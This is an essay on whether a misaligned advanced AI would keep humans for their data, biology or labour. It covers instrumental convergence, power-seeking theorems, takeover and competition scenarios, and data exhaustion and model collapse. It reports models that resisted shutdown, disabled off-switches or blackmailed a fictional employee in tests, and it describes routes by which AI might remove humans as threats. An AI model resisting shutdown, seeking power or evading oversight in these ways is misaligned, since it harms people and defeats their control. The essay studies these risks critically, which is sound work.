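# Would Advanced AI Have Reason to Replace Humans If Human Data and Human Biology Stayed Useful to It?

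## What the argument claims and what it must show

People who think about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a very capable AI that was indifferent to humans would still have practical reasons to keep them. Some think it would, because AI systems learn from text, pictures and judgements that people produce, and a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. On this view, an AI that got rid of people would lose something useful. Others answer that useful things are often replaced by better ones. They argue that such an AI would look for more efficient sources of data and labour, and would have other uses for the land, energy and materials that people depend on.

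The first position, the usefulness argument, is that AI would keep humans because human data or human biology serves its goals. That one sentence combines several claims that need quite different evidence.

### Terms

*Advanced AI* means AI systems that plan and act on their own and match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, such as a system that could run a drug company's research, lawsuits and accounts without human staff. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of earlier literature, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for nearly the same thing. *Superintelligence* means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. It could, for example, design in a week a chip factory that would take the world's engineers decades. The distinction matters because an advanced AI might still need people to run its power stations,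 while a superintelligence might find a way to do without them.

A *misaligned AI* has goals that conflict with what its developers and other people intend, but it need not be hostile. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine whose goal is to satisfy human preferences. It might alter people's brains until their desires became easy to satisfy.

*Replacement* covers three outcomes, and one can happen without the others. Humans might lose their work because machines do every job better and for less. They could then live well on the profits of automated industry, having lost perhaps nothing else. Humans might also lose control over their future, and this could happen without a fight. In one route that the survey describes, AI systems make more and more of the decisions and become harder to replace. Finally, humans might die out. The usefulness argument is mainly a reply to this last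 fear. Even if it is entirely sound, humans could be kept for their usefulness, as cattle are, and have no more control over their future than cattle do.

A reason to keep something can be instrumental or final. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to want something as a means to a further goal, as a farmer wants a hen for its eggs. A *final reason* is a reason to want it for its own sake, as a farmer may want an old dog that no longer herds. The online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this distinction to horses after the arrival of engines, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* A few horses stayed useful, and people who loved horses kept some others. A superintelligence would likewise keep humans only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them in particular.

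The usefulness argument rests wholly on instrumental reasons, which can favor either keeping humans or replacing them, since people supply some resources and use up others. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, extra resources or continued operation may have instrumental value for an AI even when neither is a final goal, though whether they do depends on the system and its constraints.

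### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Humans supply something that serves the AI's goals.
2. No machine, recording, simulation or smaller human population supplies it more cheaply.
3. Its value exceeds the best other use of human upkeep plus any danger humans pose.
4. This stays true after a transition period.
5. The AI recognises this and acts on it.
6. What the AI keeps is humanity living tolerably.

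Together, the first five imply that AI keeps humans. The sixth is needed because people usually offer the argument as reassurance, and it would not be reassuring if AI kept humans the way people keep cattle in a feedlot.

Premise 1 is well supported, at least for now. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes how a large language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict missing or following words in billions of texts that people wrote. Developers then adjust its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's reactions to the model's answers to guide further training.

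The fact that AI uses human data today supports premise 1 but none of the others, though many informal versions of the argument go straight from it to the conclusion. Those billions of texts are already recorded, so a model can learn from Darwin's letters even though Darwin is dead. The same paper notes that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay frozen after training, so the model learns nothing lasting from the people who talk to it unless a developer trains it again. Today's systems therefore depend on an archive plus whatever living people add to it. That doesn't settle how much living people add, what a substitute would cost, or whether either figure will be the same in fifty years.

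Premises 2 and 3 are about prices, and a little notation helps. Let $V$ be the value, for the AI's goals, of what humans supply. Let $S$ be the cost of getting the same thing from the cheapest substitute. Let $U$ be the cost of upkeep, meaning the land, energy and materials needed to keep people alive and able to work. The relevant price here is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of those resources. Let $D$ be the expected damage that people might do to the AI's plans. If danger counts as part of what humans cost, premise 2 requires $S > U + D$ and premise 3 requires $V > U + D$. Together:

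$$\min(V, S) > U + D$$

So being very valuable isn't enough. Suppose human judgements were worth 100 units to an AI, upkeep and danger came to 40, and a simulation could deliver equally good judgements for 30. Keeping people would leave the AI 60 units ahead, and switching to the simulation would leave it 70 ahead. Raise the value of the judgements to a million and the simulation still wins by 10. (Removing people would have a cost too, which counts in their favour. But that protects anything that is hard to remove, useful or not.)

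The calculation also depends on the number of people. A few thousand might supply nearly all the variety an AI could use, in which case the eight-billionth person would add almost nothing. The argument may therefore give an AI reason to keep only a small group of humans, which is why premise 2 includes a smaller human population among the substitutes.

Most critics dispute premise 2. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the same online companion, accepts that humans are useful for many things but denies that they are the best solution to most of them. Its evidence comes from narrow fields. A human and an AI playing chess together do worse than the AI alone, and doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. It also argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need people for their diversity of views, because it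 could design AI minds that are far more varied than humans and cheaper to run. The chess result is decent evidence that human help stops being worth having at some tasks, but weaker evidence about data, since a system that gains nothing from a human partner can still gain something from human text. On physical labour, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) asserts that robots and other machinery would be much cheaper and more reliable than forced human workers. This claim about $S$ needs engineering figures to support it.

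The danger term in premise 3 creates a problem for the argument's supporters, because people can threaten to stop supplying an AI that depends on them, or switch it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself could rationally try to end its dependence on humans, to be surer that nobody could shut it down. On that reasoning, the more an AI needs people, the more it gains by ending that need. The paper allows that humans and a weaker AI could make a mutually beneficial deal, but argues that it would probably last only until the AI could take over.

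Premise 4 concerns time, and all four quantities change over time. $S$ falls as machines improve. $V$ may also fall once an AI has learned most of what people can teach it. $U$ rises if the AI finds better uses for land and energy. $D$ probably shrinks eventually, since people pose less of a threat to a stronger AI, and this is the only one of these trends that clearly helps the usefulness argument. A supporter has to show that the inequality still holds despite these changes for as long as people hope to exist. Showing that an AI would need people for thirty years isn't enough.

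Premise 5 can fail even if the first four hold. An AI might misjudge how useful people are to it, or have goals that extend only a few years ahead. Several competing AIs might each gain by seizing resources that people need to live, even though all of them would share the loss of human data, just as fishing fleets can deplete a sea they all depend on. A mistake could also help people, since an AI that wrongly believed it needed humans would protect them as long as it believed this.

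On premise 6, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers an AI with an odd preference that ranks humans highly. It argues that such an AI probably still wouldn't keep humans alive, and that if it did, there would be no real chance of it keeping them healthy, happy and free. "No real chance" seems too strong for a claim about unknown preferences. Still, anyone who offers human usefulness as reassurance has to explain why humans would also live well while being useful.

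### From Butler to the present

The argument is older than computers. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, found that writers applied Darwin's ideas to machinery almost as soon as he published *The Origin of Species*. One was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman in New Zealand, who sent a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" to the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. The letter later appeared in *Canterbury Pieces*.

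Butler thought that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them, turn dead machines into new ones and, above all, help them reproduce. If mankind vanished, he wrote, the machines would be as badly off as the British would be if they lost all their animals and all foreign trade at once. He even supposed that people might be better off domesticated, arguing that meat-eating had added more to the happiness of farm animals than it had taken away, a claim some people would dispute.

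Butler gave up premise 4 in the letter. He wrote that the dependence would last only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and he saw that people had every incentive to develop them, since machinery was already helping to make machinery. He didn't find the argument comforting either, and ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

The literature was still thin a century and a half later. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was drafting a survey he later published with Yampolskiy, publicly asked for examples of the claim that AI is no great risk because "they will need us". He felt sure he had heard it often, but he had only two sources, Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human minds can see the truth of statements that a given machine cannot prove. As one commenter pointed out,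 that argument is about whether machines can equal minds, and even if it were right it would give an AI little reason to keep anyone alive. Other readers offered half-remembered conversations about gratitude, and the *Matrix* films. The published survey has no "they will need us" category. Under "do nothing", Sotala and Yampolskiy list the views that AGI is too distant to worry about, that it poses little risk, and that human extinction wouldn't matter.

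Sotala asked for arguments that destroying humans would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable. He set aside the economic argument that AI would do better by trading with people than by destroying them, because he already had enough sources for it. The trade argument relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would, even if it is worse at making everything. Humans could therefore be worth trading with even if they were completely replaceable. But the trade argument assumes that humans already exist, and the irreplaceability argument has to settle whether an AI would use resources to keep them in existence.

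The best-known suggestion that reached Sotala came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point past which self-accelerating technology makes the future unknowable. An interviewer reported Vinge's view that if all the machines disappeared, people would build up to a singularity again, so keeping humans is a kind of backup. Vinge (2007) had publicly made a similar case in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, arguing that AIs would be wise enough to keep people as a fallback because humans are intelligences that can function without massive connectivity.

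This version is clever because a backup doesn't have to be good at anything in normal times, but it has two weak points. An AI could store copies of itself in dormant or distant machines, which may require fewer resources than keeping a civilisation as a backup. And a rebuilt technology would serve the lost AI's goals only if the new machines shared them, which nothing in the story guarantees. When the host asked how long AIs would spend being smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them, Vinge answered, "About four hours." That sounds like a joke, but it implies that premise 5 might fail for a while, which could be long enough for AIs to exterminate people.

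Later writers have based versions of the argument on biology, data and labour. The scientist James Lovelock, who proposed that living things regulate the Earth's climate, imagined intelligent beings made wholly of engineered materials and called them cyborgs. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) argued that they will need people and the rest of the organic world to keep the planet cool, "initially at least". With that qualification he concedes, as Butler did with "until", that the need may not last. Plants and plankton do much of the cooling Lovelock had in mind, so it isn't obvious why the cyborgs would need humans as well. He thought they might exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. A writer in UnHerd objected that such powerful machines might remove the warm atmosphere altogether.

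In the data version, people survive as judges and test subjects. An essay in Scientific American predicts that "human feedback provider" will be the last human job, because AI will need people to test its understanding of them, as the chess computer Deep Blue needed Garry Kasparov. The job ends once a computer understands people completely. *AI needs people so it won't be like Terminator movie* argues that an AI would want people to judge and create things because they differ from one another and from AI. It grants that an AI could get similar variety by raising robots one at a time, like children, but replies that this would take enormous resources. That reply at least addresses premise 2, though it doesn't estimate the resources needed. A related essay, *AI Needs Us?*, holds that humans are too complex to simulate with few resources, and Alexey Turchin has written a letter to future AI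 giving reasons to spare humanity.

The labour version of the argument is the most recent. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) observes that people already spend their working lives building power stations and server farms, expanding chip production and mining rare earths. He adds that they do it willingly and cheaply, believing that the machines serve them. This description of 2026 is hard to fault, and it supports premise 1 about as well as anything could. Stock then asks why a sensible superintelligence would want to get rid of such servants.

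## Why an AI might remove humans without hating them

Stock's question has a well-known answer that doesn't involve hostility. A builder might clear a wood because he wants the land, even though he has nothing against the birds in it. In a line from Yudkowsky that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it could use your atoms for something else. The argument from this indifference to human extinction has several steps, and critics have challenged each one.

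### Means that serve almost any goal

The argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to want many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and their goals and to acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

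*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to keep anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would no longer work towards chess. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any project, so it has a reason to get more of them too. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that an agent gains by taking resources early, since it can use them for longer and keep others from using them.

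The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the convergence thesis more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is useful to people with many different goals, but they don't have a drive to do it. He paired the thesis with a second one, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that is right, great intelligence wouldn't by itself make an AI care about people.

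Giving an AI a modest goal may not help. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI keeps going as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. The example depends heavily on that condition, because even a slight preference for leaving things alone would stop the process.

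Bostrom also describes cases where the thesis is weak. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it has no easy way to gather resources or if its rivals are equally strong. But he concludes that cooperation based on instrumental reasons lasts only as long as it serves the agent's goals, which counts directly against the usefulness argument. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi might work alongside people for decades, then turn on them as soon as it expected to get more digits without them.

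### From "useful" to "seize everything"

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals, the second is that many agents will therefore pursue power, and the third is that many agents will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

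Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem from 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. They define the power of a state as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

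Here $V^*_R$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only future rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more possible futures have more power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Shutdown usually has only one possible future, staying shut down, so most shufflings favor avoiding it. In a much simplified case, suppose an agent must choose one of four permanent outcomes, one of which is shutdown. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes, only a quarter make shutdown the best choice.

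Thorstad's main objection is that nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values is mathematically possible, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favor entering the network. So either designers have an easy fix, or counting reward functions is not good evidence of what an agent would do. This seems a convincing objection to using the theorem to forecast an AI's behavior.

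Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that randomly chosen desires would only bias agents towards certain actions. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

Two replies defend a weaker form of convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives an AI's incentive to escape human override without assuming how likely different goals are, which avoids part of Gallow's criticism. But it concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't a prediction. Tarsney (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025) finds some truth in convergence but thinks it may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a superintelligence might be one.

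The bank example also works less well for an indifferent AI. Thorstad's other values hold him back, but an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would lack those values, so only risk and expense would restrain it. His criticism is therefore strongest against the claim that developers are likely to build such an AI. He notes that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer shows that it could recognise the right thing to say. A disaster caused by an AI taking instructions too literally is therefore less likely, but the answer is weak evidence of how a much stronger system would act.

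### Would an AI have one overriding goal?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen rejects the idea that an AI would have a single goal directing everything it does. Living things seek resources and defend themselves because natural selection eliminated those that didn't. Language models have no such history. Developers built them to answer other people's requests, and a model does nothing to restore a failing power supply. Models also absorb many human values from human text, and Heylighen argues that these values filter out bizarre plans before a model considers them. A model asked to maximise paperclip production wouldn't suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

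Heylighen also argues that no machine could judge every step by its effect on one final goal, because the real world has far more possibilities than chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, chess alone has roughly $4\times10^{88}$ possible sequences of play, more than the number of particles in the universe. He adds that a machine could never finish removing all obstacles to its goal, since the obstacles to making paperclips include rust, termites and sunspots. He concludes that extermination scenarios are astronomically implausible.

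Heylighen's computational argument rules out a perfect optimiser, but it doesn't seem to rule out a competent planner, which would be enough to displace people. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible sequence of moves, and an AI wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice that people can switch it off. Humans also have many inconsistent values and can't calculate the best plan, yet they have taken over a large share of the land that other species used.

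His point about where goals come from is more serious. If AI systems inherit some concern for people from human text, they aren't indifferent, and the rest of the case for displacement may not apply to them. How reliably training can produce that concern is still an open question.

### Three ways humans could lose

Supposing that an AI is indifferent and capable, it could harm people in several ways, and these rest on different assumptions.

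| Route | Goals | Power | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a threat | Any long-term goal that people could obstruct | Enough to defeat humanity at an acceptable risk | One, or several acting together |
| By-product of industry | Goals that more resources keep advancing, with almost no weight on people | Enough to expand industry despite human resistance | One or many |
| Competition | No particular goal, but some AIs spend less on people than others do | Enough, between them, to control most resources | Many, with nobody able to restrain them |

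**Removing a threat.** An AI with a long-term goal has reason to act against anyone who could switch it off, change its goal or take its resources. This threat is the danger term $D$ in premise 3. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and a second one with different goals could be a serious rival to the first, even though people themselves might be no match for it in a direct fight.

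The AI could respond to that danger without killing anyone, perhaps by confiscating advanced chips and watching the factories that make them. Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues more generally, in an entry for the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. People and jellyfish, for example, sometimes harm each other, but swimmers mostly just go elsewhere. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to exterminate people but also easier to avoid them, so he concludes that greater ability alone doesn't make extermination more likely.

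An advanced AI might be able to live safely alongside humans, as humans do with jellyfish, but jellyfish can't build a rival to humanity, while people might build a rival to the AI. Avoiding a danger also takes effort for as long as the danger lasts, while eliminating it takes effort only once, which matters to an agent planning for millions of years. And a balance between powerful agents often depends on each being able to hurt the other, but people may not be able to hurt a superintelligence.

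Developers mostly train AI to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, although the world changes in response to the AI. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, argues that a superintelligence trained this way would be unlikely to cooperate. Brennan-Marquez is still right that conflicting goals aren't enough to produce a catastrophe. An AI would remove people to protect itself only if that looked better than containing them.

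An AI could destroy people as a by-product of industry, without seeing them as a threat. Humans have wiped out many rainforest species by clearing land, without paying those species any attention. An AI that kept building power stations, factories and computers might eventually want the land, water and energy that people need. Bostrom points out that faster computing, backup systems and defences could easily use more than one planet's worth of resources.

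An AI that gave people no weight at all would have a reason not to spare them even if sparing them meant giving up very little. Space contains vastly more material than Earth, so the AI might not give up much, but it would start on Earth, where the nearest resources are. It would need some reason to spare people, and their usefulness is one possible reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that being useful to an AI would be enough to protect humans. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying. It makes a similar objection to xAI's plan to make its AI care about truth and curiosity.

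Yudkowsky and Soares test this kind of reasoning with a less appealing goal, symmetry. People would serve that goal to some extent, since their bodies are fairly symmetrical and they make a lot of car wheels. But an AI that wanted symmetry could rearrange the same atoms into more symmetrical objects, or build factories that made such objects faster than people do. Even if it specifically wanted human symmetry, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person than to keep everyone else. They conclude that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

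This argument is persuasive for an AI with mature technology and a goal unrelated to people, but weaker for an early AI, because humans already exist and the more efficient alternative would have to be built. An AI might keep using less efficient human workers for a long time if replacing them took a lot of resources.

The argument also has something in common with Turner's theorem. There are so many ways to arrange matter that any particular arrangement, such as living humans, is unlikely to be the best for a goal picked at random. But developers train AI on human text and human reactions, so its goals might well refer to people. An AI that wanted human approval, for instance, would rank humans, or something close to them, very highly. The cloning point would still apply, because such an AI might do better by creating people who were easier to please. Its goal might therefore not protect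 the people alive today.

Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people could lose out through competition even if no single AI set out to dominate. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI can meet all three because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. AI systems might also go through several generations in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

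Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its own AI only to avoid getting caught, the rival's AI has more options and will generally do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems as selfish if those systems happen to be harder to understand and therefore to control.

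Even a small expense for human upkeep could matter over a long period. Suppose, for illustration, that one group of AIs grows by 10% a year and another grows by 9% because it spends part of its output on people. If they start out equal, the first group will be about two and a half times as large as the second after a century and nearly a hundred times as large after five centuries.

Competition wouldn't drive out people who contributed more than the resources needed to support them, since AIs that supported them would benefit. Hendrycks expects people to be that useful only temporarily. He grants that AIs might at first include humans in their decisions for variety, but argues that once AIs are better at possibly every kind of thinking, adding humans would be like adding toddlers to a jury.

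Heylighen disagrees with Hendrycks about what selection favors. He argues that people have so far chosen the AI systems they find useful, which favors submissive and even flattering systems. This is a good objection as long as people do the choosing. Hendrycks thinks commercial and military rivalry will push people to increasingly hand decisions to AI, including which AIs to build next. But Heylighen also warns that AIs selected for their ability to reproduce independently could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and might compete with people for electricity. He advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate. The two largely agree about what uncontrolled selection could produce, but differ over whether people will let it happen.

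Competition is not inevitable either. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop it, and a single dominant AI could too. Beren Millidge's *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) calls the picture of one dominant AI "monotheism" and that of many competing AIs "polytheism". If one AI wins outright, the outcome depends on its goals. If many compete, even well-designed AIs could lose ground to ones that devote fewer resources to people. Goal preservation, the tendency that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, might slow this down, since an AI that valued people would have reason to give its successors the same values.

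### What tests of self-preservation can show

If instrumental convergence is right, AI systems should sometimes resist being switched off even when nobody has trained them to value survival. A later revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites work from 2016 in which agents disabled their off-switches. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which language models played games, and those fine-tuned to maximise the score took the most power-seeking actions.

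In 2025 researchers ran staged tests on language models already in public use. Some models interfered with a script meant to shut them down, and some tried to blackmail a fictional employee who planned to replace them. In many other runs models complied, and the results depended heavily on the instructions and the scenario. Deployed models can therefore show self-preserving behaviour, but these tests didn't show a drive that operates in every situation.

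Neither result clearly shows how a far stronger system would behave. A model may resist because it is continuing a familiar story about a rebellious machine, especially if the test leaves it few other options, or comply because it has recognised the test. Training can also hide the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising visible power-seeking might teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

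Better test design may not be enough to show whether an AI cares about surviving. An AI that can't run without its developer's servers has little to gain from resisting shutdown. It might comply because it doesn't care about surviving, or because it does care but expects resistance to fail. The two kinds of AI would behave differently only if they believed resistance would work. Researchers can't safely give a superintelligence a real chance to escape human control, and the more capable it is, the more likely it is to notice that a chance is fake.

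## What human-made data gives to AI, and what happens without it

Human-made data means the text, recordings, judgements and demonstrations that people produce. How far it supports the usefulness argument depends on what living people still add to the data AI already has, and on what happens to AI if they stop.

### What people contribute to training

Developers first train a language model to predict human text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and ways of reasoning from text that people nearly always wrote for other purposes.

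A model with only this training continues text, whether or not the result is helpful. Given a question, it might add four more, as if writing an exam paper. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers to sample requests, called demonstrations, and train the model to imitate them.

People also compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which answer a person would choose. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody reads, so developers need a fairly small number of human judgements. However, the main model may learn to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and then developers need new judgements.

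As models have improved, developers have needed people who know things the models don't. A tax lawyer might write a hard case and a marking scheme, then grade the model's answers. The model can attempt the same case thousands of times. For some tasks, such as games and formal proofs, a computer can grade the attempts.

Text stays useful indefinitely, but people's judgements of one model's answers are less useful for the next model, which makes different mistakes. If living people have lasting value as a source of data, it is probably more as judges and experts than as writers of ordinary text.

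### The supply of human text

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have twice forecast when training would use up the public text that people have written. In the first forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text by about 2024. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, which presents the same forecast, put the date before 2026 and expected lower-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

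In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues moved their central estimate of when high-quality text would run out to 2028. They had originally counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than collections of books and papers, which made their estimate of the stock five times larger. Research also showed that a model can go through the same text several times and keep learning, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

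The new estimate started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. With some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, the indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without hurting performance. After also allowing for repeated use, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

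To turn this into a date, they needed to know how much text a training run uses. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and earlier research had found that a model makes the best use of a given amount of computing with about 20 tokens per parameter. For a run of $C$ operations, the number of tokens $D$ is therefore

$$D=\sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run of $5\times10^{28}$ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. The forecast gave an 80% chance that developers would reach this point between 2026 and 2032. They would reach it sooner if they "overtrained" by training a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would bring the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

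The start of that range has now arrived, and AI has kept improving. One reason may be that a very large training run can still fit well within the supply. The formula gives only 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock, for a run of $10^{26}$ operations, about twice what the researchers estimated for GPT-4. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. Leading developers often don't disclose what they train on, so it is hard to be more exact. Public estimates of how well a model can learn from repeated text may also be too pessimistic, because they come largely from a time when developers had little reason to use text sparingly.

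Developers can also stretch the supply of text by making a model larger without giving it more to train on. Villalobos and colleagues think this could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in computing before the gains run out. Another option is to have one model write training text for another. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares two forms of this synthetic data, web pages that a model has rephrased and "textbooks" that a model has written, each mixed with natural text. Rephrasing relies on text that people have already written, but it doesn't require them to write more.

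If text did run short, keeping people alive to write more wouldn't help much. The datasets for notable language models have grown about 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by 0% to 10% a year. They also consider paying people to type. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as the public web archive Common Crawl holds, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day as a by-product of answering users. At that rate, they would produce about half as much in a year as the ten million typists.

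### How a model forgets

When developers replace human text with machine-written text, training each model on the output of the one before, the models can lose variety and accuracy with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse, and it occurs even in a very small example.

The heights of adult men roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how spread out the heights are. Suppose a very simple AI model consists of just these two numbers. It learns them from $n$ real heights, then generates $n$ new heights at random from the learned curve. A second model learns from the generated heights alone, a third learns from the second model's output, and so on.

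The maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the curve that makes the observed heights most probable, gives the variance as

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the sample. This is slightly too small on average, because the heights in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The expected value is $(1-\frac1n)\sigma^2$. Each generation repeats the error, so after $t$ generations

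$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=100$, each generation loses on average 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) is left after 100 generations. A few chains of models that keep much more of their variance raise this average. In a typical chain only about 13% is left, and the men the last model generates vary much less in height than those in the original data.

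Statisticians usually correct the shortfall by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This makes the estimate right on average, but the variance still collapses because each generation multiplies it by a random factor, and random factors that average 1 tend to shrink whatever they multiply. For example, if one generation raises the variance by half and the next cuts it by half, only three quarters of it is left. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with the corrected estimate, the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1.

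Rare words disappear first. A word that occurs once in a million-word text has about a 37% chance of being absent from a new million-word text with the same word frequencies. Once it is missing, later models in the chain cannot learn it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original text survives $k$ generations with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. Over 100 generations, that minimum is 63% for a word that occurred 100 times and 1% for a word that occurred once.

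Suresh and colleagues conclude that these losses take a long time in simple cases. With a million heights per generation, the average variance would take a million generations to fall to 37% of its starting value. Real models can deteriorate much faster because they make other errors too. A model may be unable to represent the data properly, just as a single bell curve can't fit data with two humps, or its training may settle on a poor fit.

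### Replacing data and adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Training on these real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

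They then had the model write a 64-token continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, trained the next model on the results, and repeated this for nine generations. Without any of the original text, the later models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model in the chain wrote muddled text about architecture, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

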